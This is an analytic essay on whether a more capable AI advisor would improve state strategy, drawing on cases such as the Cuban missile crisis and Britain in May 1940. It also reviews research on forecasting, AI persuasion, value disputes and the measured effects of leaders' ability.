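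Kennedy faced at least as much domestic political pressure as Johnson did. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and Republicans were accusing him of weakness over Cuba. The blockade satisfied the demand for action at much less risk. To end the crisis, Kennedy also promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he kept that promise secret because allies and voters might not have accepted it.

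The choice looks even better now than it did at the time. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that Kennedy's advisors did not know about, so an invasion after the air strike could have met a nuclear response. The advisors avoided this danger without being aware of it because they chose a plan that depended less on information they lacked.

Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently. That is a good reason to want an abler advisor. If it can set out in one night the objections that took capable officials most of a week, it helps a leader with only one night the most. She would still need time to absorb the objections, and some of the six days of deliberation in 1962 went into changing minds. The crisis is also not a typical case, since Allison and others have studied it so closely partly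 because it ended well.

### Forecasts that few agencies wanted

If officials wanted only the best available analysis, they would have adopted forecasting tournaments and prediction markets long ago. Both cost little, and their accuracy is documented. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets in which staff at Google, Ford and a third firm bet on things like sales and project deadlines. The markets' squared errors were up to 25% lower than those of the firms' own expert forecasts. Yet few companies have kept such a market for long. The American intelligence agencies closed theirs after about a decade, and the methods that won IARPA's tournament did not become standard in intelligence assessments. Exceptions include a forecasting platform that the British government opened to its officials in 2020.

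The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, blames office politics for resistance to them. If a program has a 30% chance of finishing on time, and the finance department funds only programs that are more likely than not to succeed, the director has good reason to avoid a market that would reveal those odds. Tetlock has made a similar point about experts, who have little to gain from a forecasting contest that an unknown amateur could win.

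Few of the tournament forecasts were about the results of a choice, which may be a less political reason that officials lost interest. If so, an advisor that forecasts the results of each option might do better.

If the obstacle was embarrassment, it would also hinder the use of an equally accurate AI forecaster, at least when the forecasts circulate. But a minister can consult an AI system alone, whereas a market needs hundreds of colleagues to take part and see the price. She can learn privately that her program is in trouble, so she may be more willing to ask. Whether she then acts on the answer depends on the same incentives as before.

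### Options that a coalition will accept

Analysis can help with the 90% of the work that Allison assigned to politics. Someone has to work out who will object to a plan, what they would accept in exchange, and how to word a proposal so that both a general and a party leader can defend it. Good political aides do this now, and a more capable advisor could do it too.

In the example of the three ministers, suppose an advisor invents a fourth option that each minister ranks second, just below his or her favorite. In a vote between the new option and the raid, only the defense minister votes for the raid. Talks and the blockade also get only one vote each against the new option, so it wins every vote by two to one and the circle disappears. The blockade of Cuba was something like this fourth option. Advisors who wanted to bomb could treat it as a first step, and those who feared a war could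 hope that no further steps would follow.

But an option that everyone ranks second can still fail. Every faction could accept Johnson's policy in Vietnam, and it led to stalemate. An advisor that searched only for what the president's coalition would accept might have recommended exactly that policy. It is more useful to search for plans that are both politically acceptable and likely to work, but sometimes there are none. Gelb and Betts describe a series of traps in which each way out made matters worse. For a time, American leaders thought they could not win with or without South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem.

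Ministers also hide what they would settle for, as hostile states do. A defense minister who would accept a blockade may insist on the raid to get more ships in return for dropping it, and he may have an able advisor of his own.

### Persuading the public and persuading a president

An abler advisor might also get its way more often by arguing better. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an unidentified partner, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several recent AI models, assigned at random. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had chatted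 with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have said in their place, but their results barely improved. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people.

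The fourth experiment tested behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A head of government may give an advisor ten minutes and a single page. An AI under those limits would argue only about as well as a champion debater, though that is probably better than most officials do.

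Unlike a president, the participants were also volunteers talking to strangers about subjects in which they had little at stake. A president hears rival advisors who attack one another's claims, and she may have trusted one of them for twenty years. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. More basically, Johnson already had enough facts and arguments. He thought withdrawal would ruin him, and further accurate claims about the war would not have changed his mind unless the advisor could also show him how to survive withdrawal politically.

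If a government could use AI to persuade voters to accept a withdrawal, its leader would have less to fear from choosing one. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Repeated conversations might keep an effect alive, though nobody has yet tested this, and the opposition could use the same systems to argue the other way. Fading would matter less if the AI were advising the leader herself, because advice about a raid that night has to persuade her only until morning.

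In these conversations, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Greater persuasive power therefore strengthens the effect of both good and bad advice. Suppose the best option raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, a wrong one lowers it by 20, and a more persuasive advisor doubles the share of its advice that the leader adopts from 40% to 80%. If the advisor is right four times in five, its average contribution rises from 4.8 points to 9.6. If it is right only two times in five, the average harm rises from 1.6 points to 3.2.

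## Strategic disputes that turn on values

The fourth premise of the skeptical argument is that some strategic disputes are about what a state should want, and analysis cannot settle them. How much this limits a more capable advisor depends on how many disputes are of this kind. People can disagree about the facts, about how much risk to accept, or about what is worth having, and a single cabinet debate often involves all three.

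Suppose the captors of the forty hostages offer to free twenty of them for a ransom. Two ministers could disagree about the offer in any of these ways:

- Facts: One minister thinks a raid has a 60% chance of freeing all forty and would otherwise free nobody, an average of 24. The other puts the chance at 40%, an average of 16. Both want as many hostages home as possible, so the first prefers the raid and the second the ransom.
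- Risk: Both accept the 60%. One goes by the average and prefers the raid. The other would rather have twenty people home for certain than face a 40% chance of getting nobody.
- Ends: Both accept the 60% and go by averages, but they also expect the raid to cost the lives of five soldiers. A minister who counts a soldier's life the same as a hostage's gets 24 − 5 = 19 and prefers the ransom. One who thinks soldiers accepted the danger when they enlisted, and counts their lives at half, gets 21.5 and prefers the raid.

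A better forecast could end the dispute over facts, but not the other two.

Analysis can still narrow a dispute about risk if the decision will come up again. Suppose the government expects ten such crises, independent and with the same odds. Raiding every time would have about a 63% chance of freeing more hostages than paying every time, and about a 17% chance of freeing fewer. A minister who refuses the single gamble might accept the policy of always raiding. If she expects only one crisis in her career, this calculation will not persuade her, and she is not wrong to refuse.

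### Britain in May 1940

In late May 1940 France was collapsing and the British army was retreating to Dunkirk. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out whether Mussolini, whose country was still neutral, would broker a settlement with Hitler. Churchill, who had been prime minister for just over two weeks, wanted to fight on. He wrote in his memoirs that the question never appeared on the War Cabinet's agenda. But ministers discussed it over three days, according to the Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940*, which draws on the confidential minutes.

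Betts uses this choice to illustrate the first of his ten critiques, that nobody can judge in advance which risks are reasonable. Churchill's decision looks wise today largely because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union a year later and then declared war on the United States. British ministers could not count on either event in May 1940. Even if they had agreed on the odds, they might have disagreed about what was worth risking.

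Suppose, with invented numbers, that Halifax and Churchill both rate surviving the war unconquered at 100 and conquest at 0, and both give Britain a 40% chance of avoiding conquest if it fights on. Fighting on is then worth 40 to each of them. Halifax rates a settlement that keeps Britain independent but gives up part of the empire at 60. Churchill rates it at 20, because he thinks independence that lasts only as long as Hitler allows it is hardly worth having. If such a settlement is available, Halifax takes it and Churchill fights, although they share every forecast.

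But nobody knew whether Hitler would offer acceptable terms. Suppose also that asking and being refused would hurt morale and cut Britain's chances from 40% to 30%. The value of asking then depends on how likely acceptable terms are.

| Chance that asking brings acceptable terms | Value of fighting on | Value of asking, to Halifax | Value of asking, to Churchill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 54 | 22 |
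| 10% | 40 | 33 | 29 |

If the chance is 80%, the two men disagree because of their values. If it is 10%, both prefer to fight on despite their different values.

Much of the argument was about the odds. Churchill told the cabinet that the chances of decent terms were a thousand to one against. Halifax thought Britain might get better terms before France left the war than it would three months later, after German bombers had reached the aircraft factories. Churchill replied that the terms would be no worse if Britain fought on and lost. Diplomat Magazine's *Cabinet's Finest Hour* quotes the minutes, in which ministers guessed that Italy would probably demand a neutral Gibraltar and Suez Canal, a demilitarized Malta, and limits on naval forces in the Mediterranean. Churchill did not believe Britain could escape by giving up Malta, Gibraltar and some African colonies, but Neville Chamberlain,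 who was in the room, wrote in his diary that Churchill would have jumped at the chance.

Churchill also said that nations which went down fighting rose again, while those which surrendered tamely were finished. This is a prediction, though it sounds like a statement about honor, and a historian could look for exceptions to it. The two men probably did differ in what they valued, but the difference seems to have been smaller than it is in the legend.

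Betts answers that a strategist can still weigh a gamble's odds against the stakes, the costs and the alternatives, so some choices are better than others. A long shot may be reasonable when the alternative is subjection but foolish when the prize is a minor colony. A more capable advisor could have helped with this. British intelligence, for example, was overestimating the strength of the German air force at the time, so a better estimate of Britain's chances was possible in principle.

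### Choosing without a ranking of values

A government that had to rank all its values before making strategy would never get started. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) made this point about public policy in general, using the example of an official who has to make policy on inflation. In principle, the official could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. He could then decide how much of each he would give up for the others, and compare all possible policies, including the abolition of prices. In practice, he aims to keep prices level, allows for one or two other goals, and ignores the rest.

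Lindblom thought that the practical method was also the better one. According to a University of Utah outline of *Muddling Through*, officials using the other method clarify their values before they analyze policies, while those using the practical method do both at once. An official doesn't need to know how much he values employment in general, only whether he would accept a little more unemployment for a little less inflation than the country has now. People with different values can also agree on a step. Lindblom's example was extending old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress wanted in order to strengthen welfare programs and conservatives wanted in order to weaken union demands for private pensions.

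Part of this case rests on the limits of human calculation, which a superhuman advisor would not share. It could compare far more policies than Lindblom's official could, including drastic ones. But it would still have to learn from people how much unemployment they would accept, and many would not know until they faced a particular choice. It might also do harm by being too clear. If an advisor had explained exactly how extending old-age insurance would affect unions and welfare spending, one side might have withdrawn its support.

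Small steps also suit some strategic decisions better than others. Halifax saw an approach to Italy as a small step that committed Britain to nothing. Churchill thought it was the top of a slippery slope, because news that Britain was asking for terms would weaken the will to fight, and breaking off the talks would not restore it.

Rittel and Webber (1973) went further than Lindblom in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They divide problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, and "wicked" ones, which include nearly all questions of public policy. Anyone who knows the rules can check whether a tame problem has been solved, but a wicked problem has no agreed test of success, because the people entitled to judge a solution hold different values and its effects keep spreading for years.

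They give the example of a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more. Arrests go up, and offenses rise slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters can point to the arrests or say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, while opponents can point to the rise in offenses. A government will have much the same argument if it imposes sanctions on a hostile state and that state's economy shrinks but its policy stays the same.

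Rittel and Webber's discussion of optimization is the part of their paper most relevant to an AI advisor. An optimizer needs a measure of performance and a list of permitted solutions. They say that setting these up is the wicked part of the problem, and probably matters more than the search that follows. The same advisor may recommend surrender if a leader tells it to minimize deaths this year, and war if she tells it to keep the alliance together whatever the consequences.

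Much of Rittel and Webber's list of ten properties of wicked problems has nothing to do with values. Nobody can rerun a freeway project or trace all its consequences in advance, and these limits on foresight would remain even if everyone wanted the same things. Another property favors a more capable advisor. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, so a planner can always do better and stops only when time, money or patience runs out. An advisor that can do a year's planning overnight would get further before it had to stop. Rittel and Webber also accept that people can judge solutions better or worse, though they deny that solutions can be true or false.

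They also object to Lindblom's case for making policy in small steps. They argue that a government that fixes a problem at too low a level may make the larger problem harder to fix. Their example is computerizing an office, which cuts costs but also entrenches the way the office already works and gives new power to whoever controls the information. A ministry that used an AI advisor only to produce its usual papers faster might also make its way of working harder to change.

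### Cheap prediction

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply the distinction between facts and values to military AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, about the present as well as the future. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

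The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates this with an umbrella. A machine can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Suppose carrying one causes 1 unit of annoyance. Someone for whom getting wet would cause 5 units should take it when the chance of rain is above 20%, and someone for whom it would cause 2 units should take it only above 50%. If the forecast is 30%, they should do different things, and a more accurate forecast of 31% would not change that.

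Goldfarb and Lindsay then draw on the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) similarly argues that as AI makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, so armies that rely on AI will depend more on people. The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is. Machines do well in logistics because it has plenty of data and clear goals. Strategy and command have poor data and difficult judgments, and Goldfarb and Lindsay leave them to people.

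The economics is sound, but it supports the skeptic's case less than it appears to. Cheap bread still matters even though it makes butter more valuable. Complements work like the steps in the product model, where improving one step raises the return on the others. A much better predictor should therefore help a leader with clear goals a great deal, though it would help least those who don't know what they want.

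The meaning of "judgment" also changes within the paper. At first it means choosing payoffs, which no forecast can supply, but later it includes noticing that the data are out of date and working out what a local political situation requires. Georgia Tech's announcement of the 2022 article describes judgment as determining the best way to act in line with one's goals and values. Finding the best way to reach a given goal is planning, which a superhuman advisor would presumably do well. Goldfarb and Lindsay were also writing about machine learning as it stood in 2020, which they did not regard as progress toward surpassing the human mind.

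Lindsay later made the narrower claim himself in *The More Dismal Science* (2024), which says that the highest form of judgment in national security is choosing which aims justify killing and dying, and how much risk a state should take when it threatens others. He thinks AI cannot make these decisions, though it might help to evaluate intelligence and scenarios. He also points out that a state can't maximize its power, influence and chances of peace all at once while keeping costs down. Theories of bargaining between states take the choice among these aims as given.

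Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to help design a campaign there. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), he reports that the models quickly produced coherent descriptions of the command's purpose, but each description worked only by ranking one of the command's roles below another. Those roles included military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. The planners eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into a single hierarchy.

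Denzel concludes that a commander asserts priorities and cannot find them in the data. He also warns that AI makes balanced, defensible plans so easy to produce that a staff may brief one before anybody has decided what matters most. This is one officer's experience with current models, and part of it weakens his conclusion. Easily produced drafts helped the planners see where the real choice lay, which he says "raises the ceiling" of planning. Priorities also depend partly on evidence. If protests by local residents could close an airbase, looking after the alliance is partly a way of keeping forces ready, and the likelihood of such protests is a factual question.

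### Holding the forecasts fixed

A cabinet can check whether a dispute is about values by holding the forecasts fixed. Each minister writes down the likely results of each option and their probabilities. They then swap papers, and each says which option would be best if the other's forecasts were right. If both change sides, they disagreed about forecasts, and if neither does, they disagree about risk or ends. To tell these last two apart, the chair can replace each gamble with a certain result and ask again. With the numbers in the table, Halifax would choose to fight if he adopted the 10% estimate, while Churchill would still fight if he adopted the 80% one. A dispute can therefore depend on forecasts for one side and on values for the other.

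The Vietnam War shows how a forecast can be mistaken for a value. American presidents treated keeping South Vietnam out of communist hands as vital, largely because they expected a defeat to bring down other governments and make American promises elsewhere less credible. Communists took over South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, but not Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia. Leaders who are repeatedly asked why they want something usually give several predictions before naming anything they want for its own sake.

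The check has weaknesses. People tend to believe forecasts that suit them, so a minister who longs for peace may sincerely overrate the chance of getting it. Ministers can also lie about what they would do, as they do in other bargaining, because an answer about a hypothetical does not commit them to anything. An AI advisor could make the check harder to cheat by asking each minister to choose in several hundred invented cases and looking for inconsistencies, though few ministers would sit through that or want their answers recorded.

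An advisor can also show what must be given up to pursue each value. Suppose an army spends $20 million a year on armored vehicles that save two soldiers' lives, and could save lives at $1 million each by buying field hospitals. Moving $10 million from vehicles to hospitals would lose one life and save ten. If all the lives count equally, this is better regardless of how much a life is worth. Government departments often pay very different amounts for the same benefit, and finding these differences is analytic work.

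A better option can remove a dispute. The ministers who weighed soldiers' lives differently were arguing about a raid expected to kill five soldiers. If an advisor finds a landing site that cuts the expected loss to two, the minister who counts every life equally calculates a net 24 − 2 = 22 lives saved, more than the twenty hostages the ransom would free. Both ministers now prefer the raid, though neither has changed their values.

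Better plans and forecasts do not settle every strategic dispute. A better landing site for a hostage rescue will not reconcile a minister who opposes any ransom on principle with one who opposes any killing. An advisor may estimate accurately how many people a country would lose defending an ally, but it cannot calculate how many the country should be willing to lose. Analysis cannot settle how much weight to give each end or how much risk to bear for it. In most disputes, those questions remain after better forecasts and plans have removed much of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is large when the best options still serve quite different ends, as they would have for Britain in 1940 if Hitler had offered tolerable peace terms.

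Even when a dispute turns on values, that limits what an advisor can decide more than what it can contribute. A government that has chosen to fight benefits from a better plan for fighting, and one that has chosen to negotiate benefits from understanding the other side better. Whether anyone else should consider the result an improvement depends on the government's goals, since a more capable advisor would also help a government bent on conquest get what it wants.

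## Whether abler leaders and advisors get better results

If analytic ability improves strategy, abler leaders and advisors should have done better than the rest. Researchers have looked for this pattern in test scores, deaths in office, university degrees and records of past crises.

### Swedish conscripts who became leaders

For decades, Sweden tested about 90% of its young men for military service, usually at 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. A written test of problem solving and of verbal, numerical, spatial and technical skills gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. The middle fifth received a 5 and the top 4% a 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a separate leadership score for maturity, energy and emotional stability.

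| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

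The third column gives the conversion that Barak and Edelman use. When Dal Bó and colleagues pool six elections, the figures change little, to 0.68 for mayors and 0.84 for members of parliament.

Barak and Edelman point out that mayors, members of parliament and chief executives make decisions with longer horizons, or for more people, than doctors and lawyers do, yet score lower on cognitive tests and earn more. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a country or a company, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in ability. They concede that firms might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find this implausible given how much firms pay. They take the scores as support for their claim that ability brings diminishing returns over long horizons.

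### What a filter selects

The doctors' high scores may reflect how people become doctors more than what the job needs. Swedish universities admit students entirely on their school grades, and among Swedish men the correlation between years of schooling and the cognitive score is 0.51. Any profession that recruits only from a competitive degree course will therefore score well, and politics does not recruit this way.

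Leaders also need many traits at once, which makes it unlikely that they will be extreme in any one of them. Sweden has 349 members of parliament and about seven million adults, or roughly one member for every 20,000. Suppose parties ranked all adults on an overall score for political talent and took the top one in 20,000, who would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean on that score. If the correlation between cognitive ability and the overall score is *r*, and all the traits follow bell curves, the members' average ability is

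4.1 × *r*.

If ability were one of 25 unrelated traits that counted equally, *r* would be 1/√25 = 0.2, and the members would average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in ability, close to the real figure. For the average to be 3 standard deviations, *r* would have to be about 0.73, and ability would account for more than half of the variation in the overall score. Barak and Edelman's test therefore shows that ability is not the dominant qualification for office, but it could still be as important as any other trait. Most adults never seek a seat, so the real competition is weaker than in this example, and *r* is probably somewhat higher than 0.2.

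Parties may also give ability more or less weight than its value in office justifies. They want candidates who can win, work with colleagues and keep members loyal. They can't see the enlistment scores, and even the conscripts never learned their exact results. A party that chose members of parliament by how well they spoke would get good speakers, even if the country needed other skills. The argument about pay is stronger for firms, whose boards have money at stake, but boards have trouble judging chief executives too. Barak and Edelman mention that people still argue about whether some famous chief executives succeeded.

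Dal Bó and colleagues interpret their data as favorable evidence about politicians' ability. The average cognitive score rises from 5.6 for unsuccessful candidates for local councils to 6.0 for councilors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Leaders of larger firms also score higher on average. Local parties put abler candidates higher on their lists, and this tendency seems stronger where elections are close. Family background explains only part of councilors' higher scores, since their lead over their own siblings is 70% as large as their lead over the whole population.

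Mayors' lead in cognitive ability also doesn't look like a side effect of choosing people with good leadership scores. Mayors are 0.7 standard deviations above average in leadership, and leadership and cognitive scores have a correlation of 0.34. Choosing on leadership alone would put mayors about 0.24 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, roughly a third of their actual lead. Parties seem to select for ability, or something closely tied to it, and to do so more strongly for bigger jobs.

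All these comparisons cover a narrow range of ability. The gap between mayors and doctors is about half a standard deviation, and the test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, 9. Suppose the files on a crisis run to 10,000 pages, and the decisive clue is on one page that could be anywhere in them. A minister who reads 200 pages has a 2% chance of finding it, and an abler one who reads 300 has a 3% chance. Someone comparing the ministers would conclude that ability hardly matters, but an advisor that read all 10,000 pages would be certain to find the clue. The benefit of greater ability could instead level off above the human range, as it does in pinball, and the Swedish scores cannot show which happens.

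Barak and Edelman also argue that, since the invention of language, progress has depended less on clever individuals than on accumulated knowledge. On their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was smarter. This is a reason to expect less from a brilliant advisor who knows only what today's staff knows, but it applies much less to an advisor that has also absorbed the record of every earlier crisis.

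### When leaders die in office

Another question is whether leaders make any difference at all. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader is misleading, because the state of the country often causes the change, as when voters throw out a government in a recession. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is close to random because it does not usually depend on the economy.

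For each death, Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth was as likely to rise as to fall, which is what one would expect, since some leaders are better than their successors and some are worse. What matters is whether it changed by more than it usually does in the same country. Let σ be the typical yearly fluctuation in growth, *T* the number of years in each average, and θ the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the average squared change across a death should exceed the usual one by a factor of

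*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ².

Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office. Growth changes around these deaths had 1.31 times the variance expected if leaders made no difference. Given that annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and the study averaged growth over five years on each side of a death, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points of growth a year, enough to make an economy 16% larger after a decade. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true figure is higher.

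The estimate is not very secure. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time on one of the two main tests and 2% on the other. The effect also appeared only in autocracies, where 29 deaths gave a *J* of 1.62, or about 2.1 points of growth. It was strongest in the nine cases where the autocracy had no political parties. The 22 deaths in democracies gave a *J* of 1.00. Jones and Olken conclude that individual leaders matter where institutions are weak, though 22 deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect in democracies.

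The economists Easterly and Pennings dispute this contrast. Using a different method, they find that leaders in non-democracies are no more likely than leaders in democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. According to their summary in *Our Research*, a list from New York University's development institute, DRI, a country's average growth under a leader is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, even if leaders do matter.

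Jones and Olken's numbers imply that one term's results reflect luck more than the contribution of a leader or the leader's advisors. Suppose differences between leaders give growth a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and yearly luck gives it one of 6 points. Over a five-year average, the standard deviation from luck falls to 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. Differences between leaders then account for about 24% of the variation in five-year records. If growth runs 4 points above a country's normal rate for five years, the best guess is that the leader contributed about 1 point.

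War is the outcome closest to strategy, and Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or foreign conflicts after leaders died. But wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths might be too small to show an effect.

Their term "quality" also covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including the leader's goals. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. The forced collectivization of farms came at least partly from what Mao wanted, and a cleverer Mao with the same aims might have collectivized more efficiently. The changes in growth after leaders' deaths are good evidence that some leaders matter a great deal, but they do not show that analytic ability is the reason.

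### Degrees and growth

Several researchers have used education as a stand-in for ability. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended the study of deaths to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, and included leaders who left because of terminal illness. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after a country lost a leader with a postgraduate degree, and by 0.05 points after it lost one without, according to figures quoted in a 2011 blog post of the same title.

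Part of the design is sound because the deaths were random, but leaders did not receive their degrees at random. An educated leader may come from a richer family, know more foreign bankers or belong to a party with different policies, and any of these could affect growth. Education is also not the same as ability. A correlation of 0.51, as in Sweden, means that schooling accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test scores.

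Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu studied the same question in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016) and found that, on most measures, leaders with college degrees did about as well as leaders without them, or worse. They used data on national leaders over the same years, close elections to the US Congress, and Brazilian towns that the government had chosen at random for audits. Leaders with degrees did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or turn out to be less corrupt.

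Studies of mayors are just as divided. In *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics*, Bastos and Sánchez (2025) compared Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2008 where a highly educated candidate barely won with those where one barely lost, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. The educated mayors spent public money differently but did not get better outcomes, and voters were no more likely to reelect them. By contrast, Pelzl and Poelhekke's *Electing Educated Leaders During Democratization* found that factory employment in Indonesia fell by 5% in the first years of democracy in districts that elected a mayor without a college education, but held steady under college-educated mayors, who raised local taxes less and provided better infrastructure. Martinez-Bravo's *Educate to Lead?* (2014) also found that more educated local politicians in Indonesia spent more on development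 projects and managed them more efficiently.

Studies of close elections could miss an effect of education. If voters value both a degree and experience, a candidate without a degree who ties with a graduate probably has something else to offer, such as ten years on the council. Comparing narrow winners with and without degrees may then also compare less experienced leaders with more experienced ones, and the two effects may cancel out. In a country with few graduates, a college degree may mark a larger difference in basic administrative skill. That might explain why the Indonesian results look better than the American ones, though nobody has tested it across these studies.

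Most of these outcomes also have little to do with strategy. A mayor who manages road building well has shown that she can run projects whose results people can inspect, and Barak and Edelman expect ability to help in that sort of work.

### Clever presidents

In *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (2006), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton estimated intelligence scores for all 42 men who had been president of the United States up to then. He started with published IQ estimates for only eight of them, which another psychologist had worked out in the 1920s from biographical records. He also had ratings of "intellectual brilliance" for 39 and of openness to experience for 32, and he filled the gaps statistically. Presidents with higher scores received better ratings for their performance in office.

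The measure of success here is as doubtful as the measure of intelligence. Historians who admire a president's record may also describe him as brilliant, so the two ratings can rise together even if brilliance did not improve the record. In Simonton's earlier work, a formula for predicting presidents' reputations included how many years they had led the country in war. By that standard, a president who avoids a needless war may look less successful than one who fights it. The sample of 42 presidents is also small, so an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to about 0.55.

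### Careful deliberation and good outcomes

The best-known evidence about advice concerns how carefully groups deliberate. In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth studied 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They used historical accounts to check each case for seven faults:

- considering too few options
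- neglecting some of the goals at stake
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting the information with a bias
- not reconsidering options rejected earlier
- not planning how to carry out the decision or what to do if it failed

Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more faults in the deliberations had worse outcomes on both measures, with correlations a little above 0.6. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even with only 19 cases, but the true correlation could be as low as 0.2.

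This result would encourage anyone hoping for better advisors, because an abler advisor could help with most of the faults on the list. But the histories that supplied the evidence were published after everyone knew how the crises had ended, and historians have more reason to look for mistakes in a disaster than in a success.

If historians find more faults after bad endings, that alone could create a link of the same size. Suppose deliberation has no effect on outcomes, every crisis involves exactly three faults, and half of the crises end badly by luck. Historians find each fault with probability 0.8 after a bad ending and 0.4 after a good one. Recorded faults then average 2.4 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes, and their correlation with bad outcomes is about 0.61.

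People judge decisions partly by how they turn out. In experiments published in 1988 as *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had participants rate decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. Participants rated the same decision, made on the same information, more highly when they learned that it had turned out well.

The political scientist David Welch challenged the 1987 study in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989). He re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, which the study had treated as a model of careful deliberation, and found more faults than Herek, Janis and Huth had. They replied that his reassessment contained major errors. Experts thus disagreed about how good the process had been in one of the most closely studied crises in history, and the correlation relies on similar judgments about 18 other crises. A difficult crisis can also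 cause both poor deliberation and a bad outcome, because it leaves officials little time and is likely to end badly whatever they do.

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow studied 39 foreign-policy cases under nine administrations in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010) and again found that better processes went with better outcomes. They also found that the way a leader fills key posts and organizes the group shapes its decisions before any particular crisis begins. This partly answers the worry about hindsight, since researchers can often establish who held which post without considering how the crisis ended. It is harder to judge a group's openness to criticism that way. A stronger test would give raters only documents written before the outcome, with the names disguised, but that would be difficult for crises as famous as these.

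### Leaders' ability and advisors' ability

The crisis studies measured habits such as listing options and planning for failure, not how able the advisors were. Groups of any ability can adopt or neglect these habits. President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 and handled the missile crisis better 18 months later with several of the same advisors, who were presumably no more intelligent the second time. If the way they deliberated made the difference, a government could get the same improvement without an abler advisor. But most groups don't keep up such habits, and officials short of time may drop them first, whereas an AI advisor could follow all of them in every crisis.

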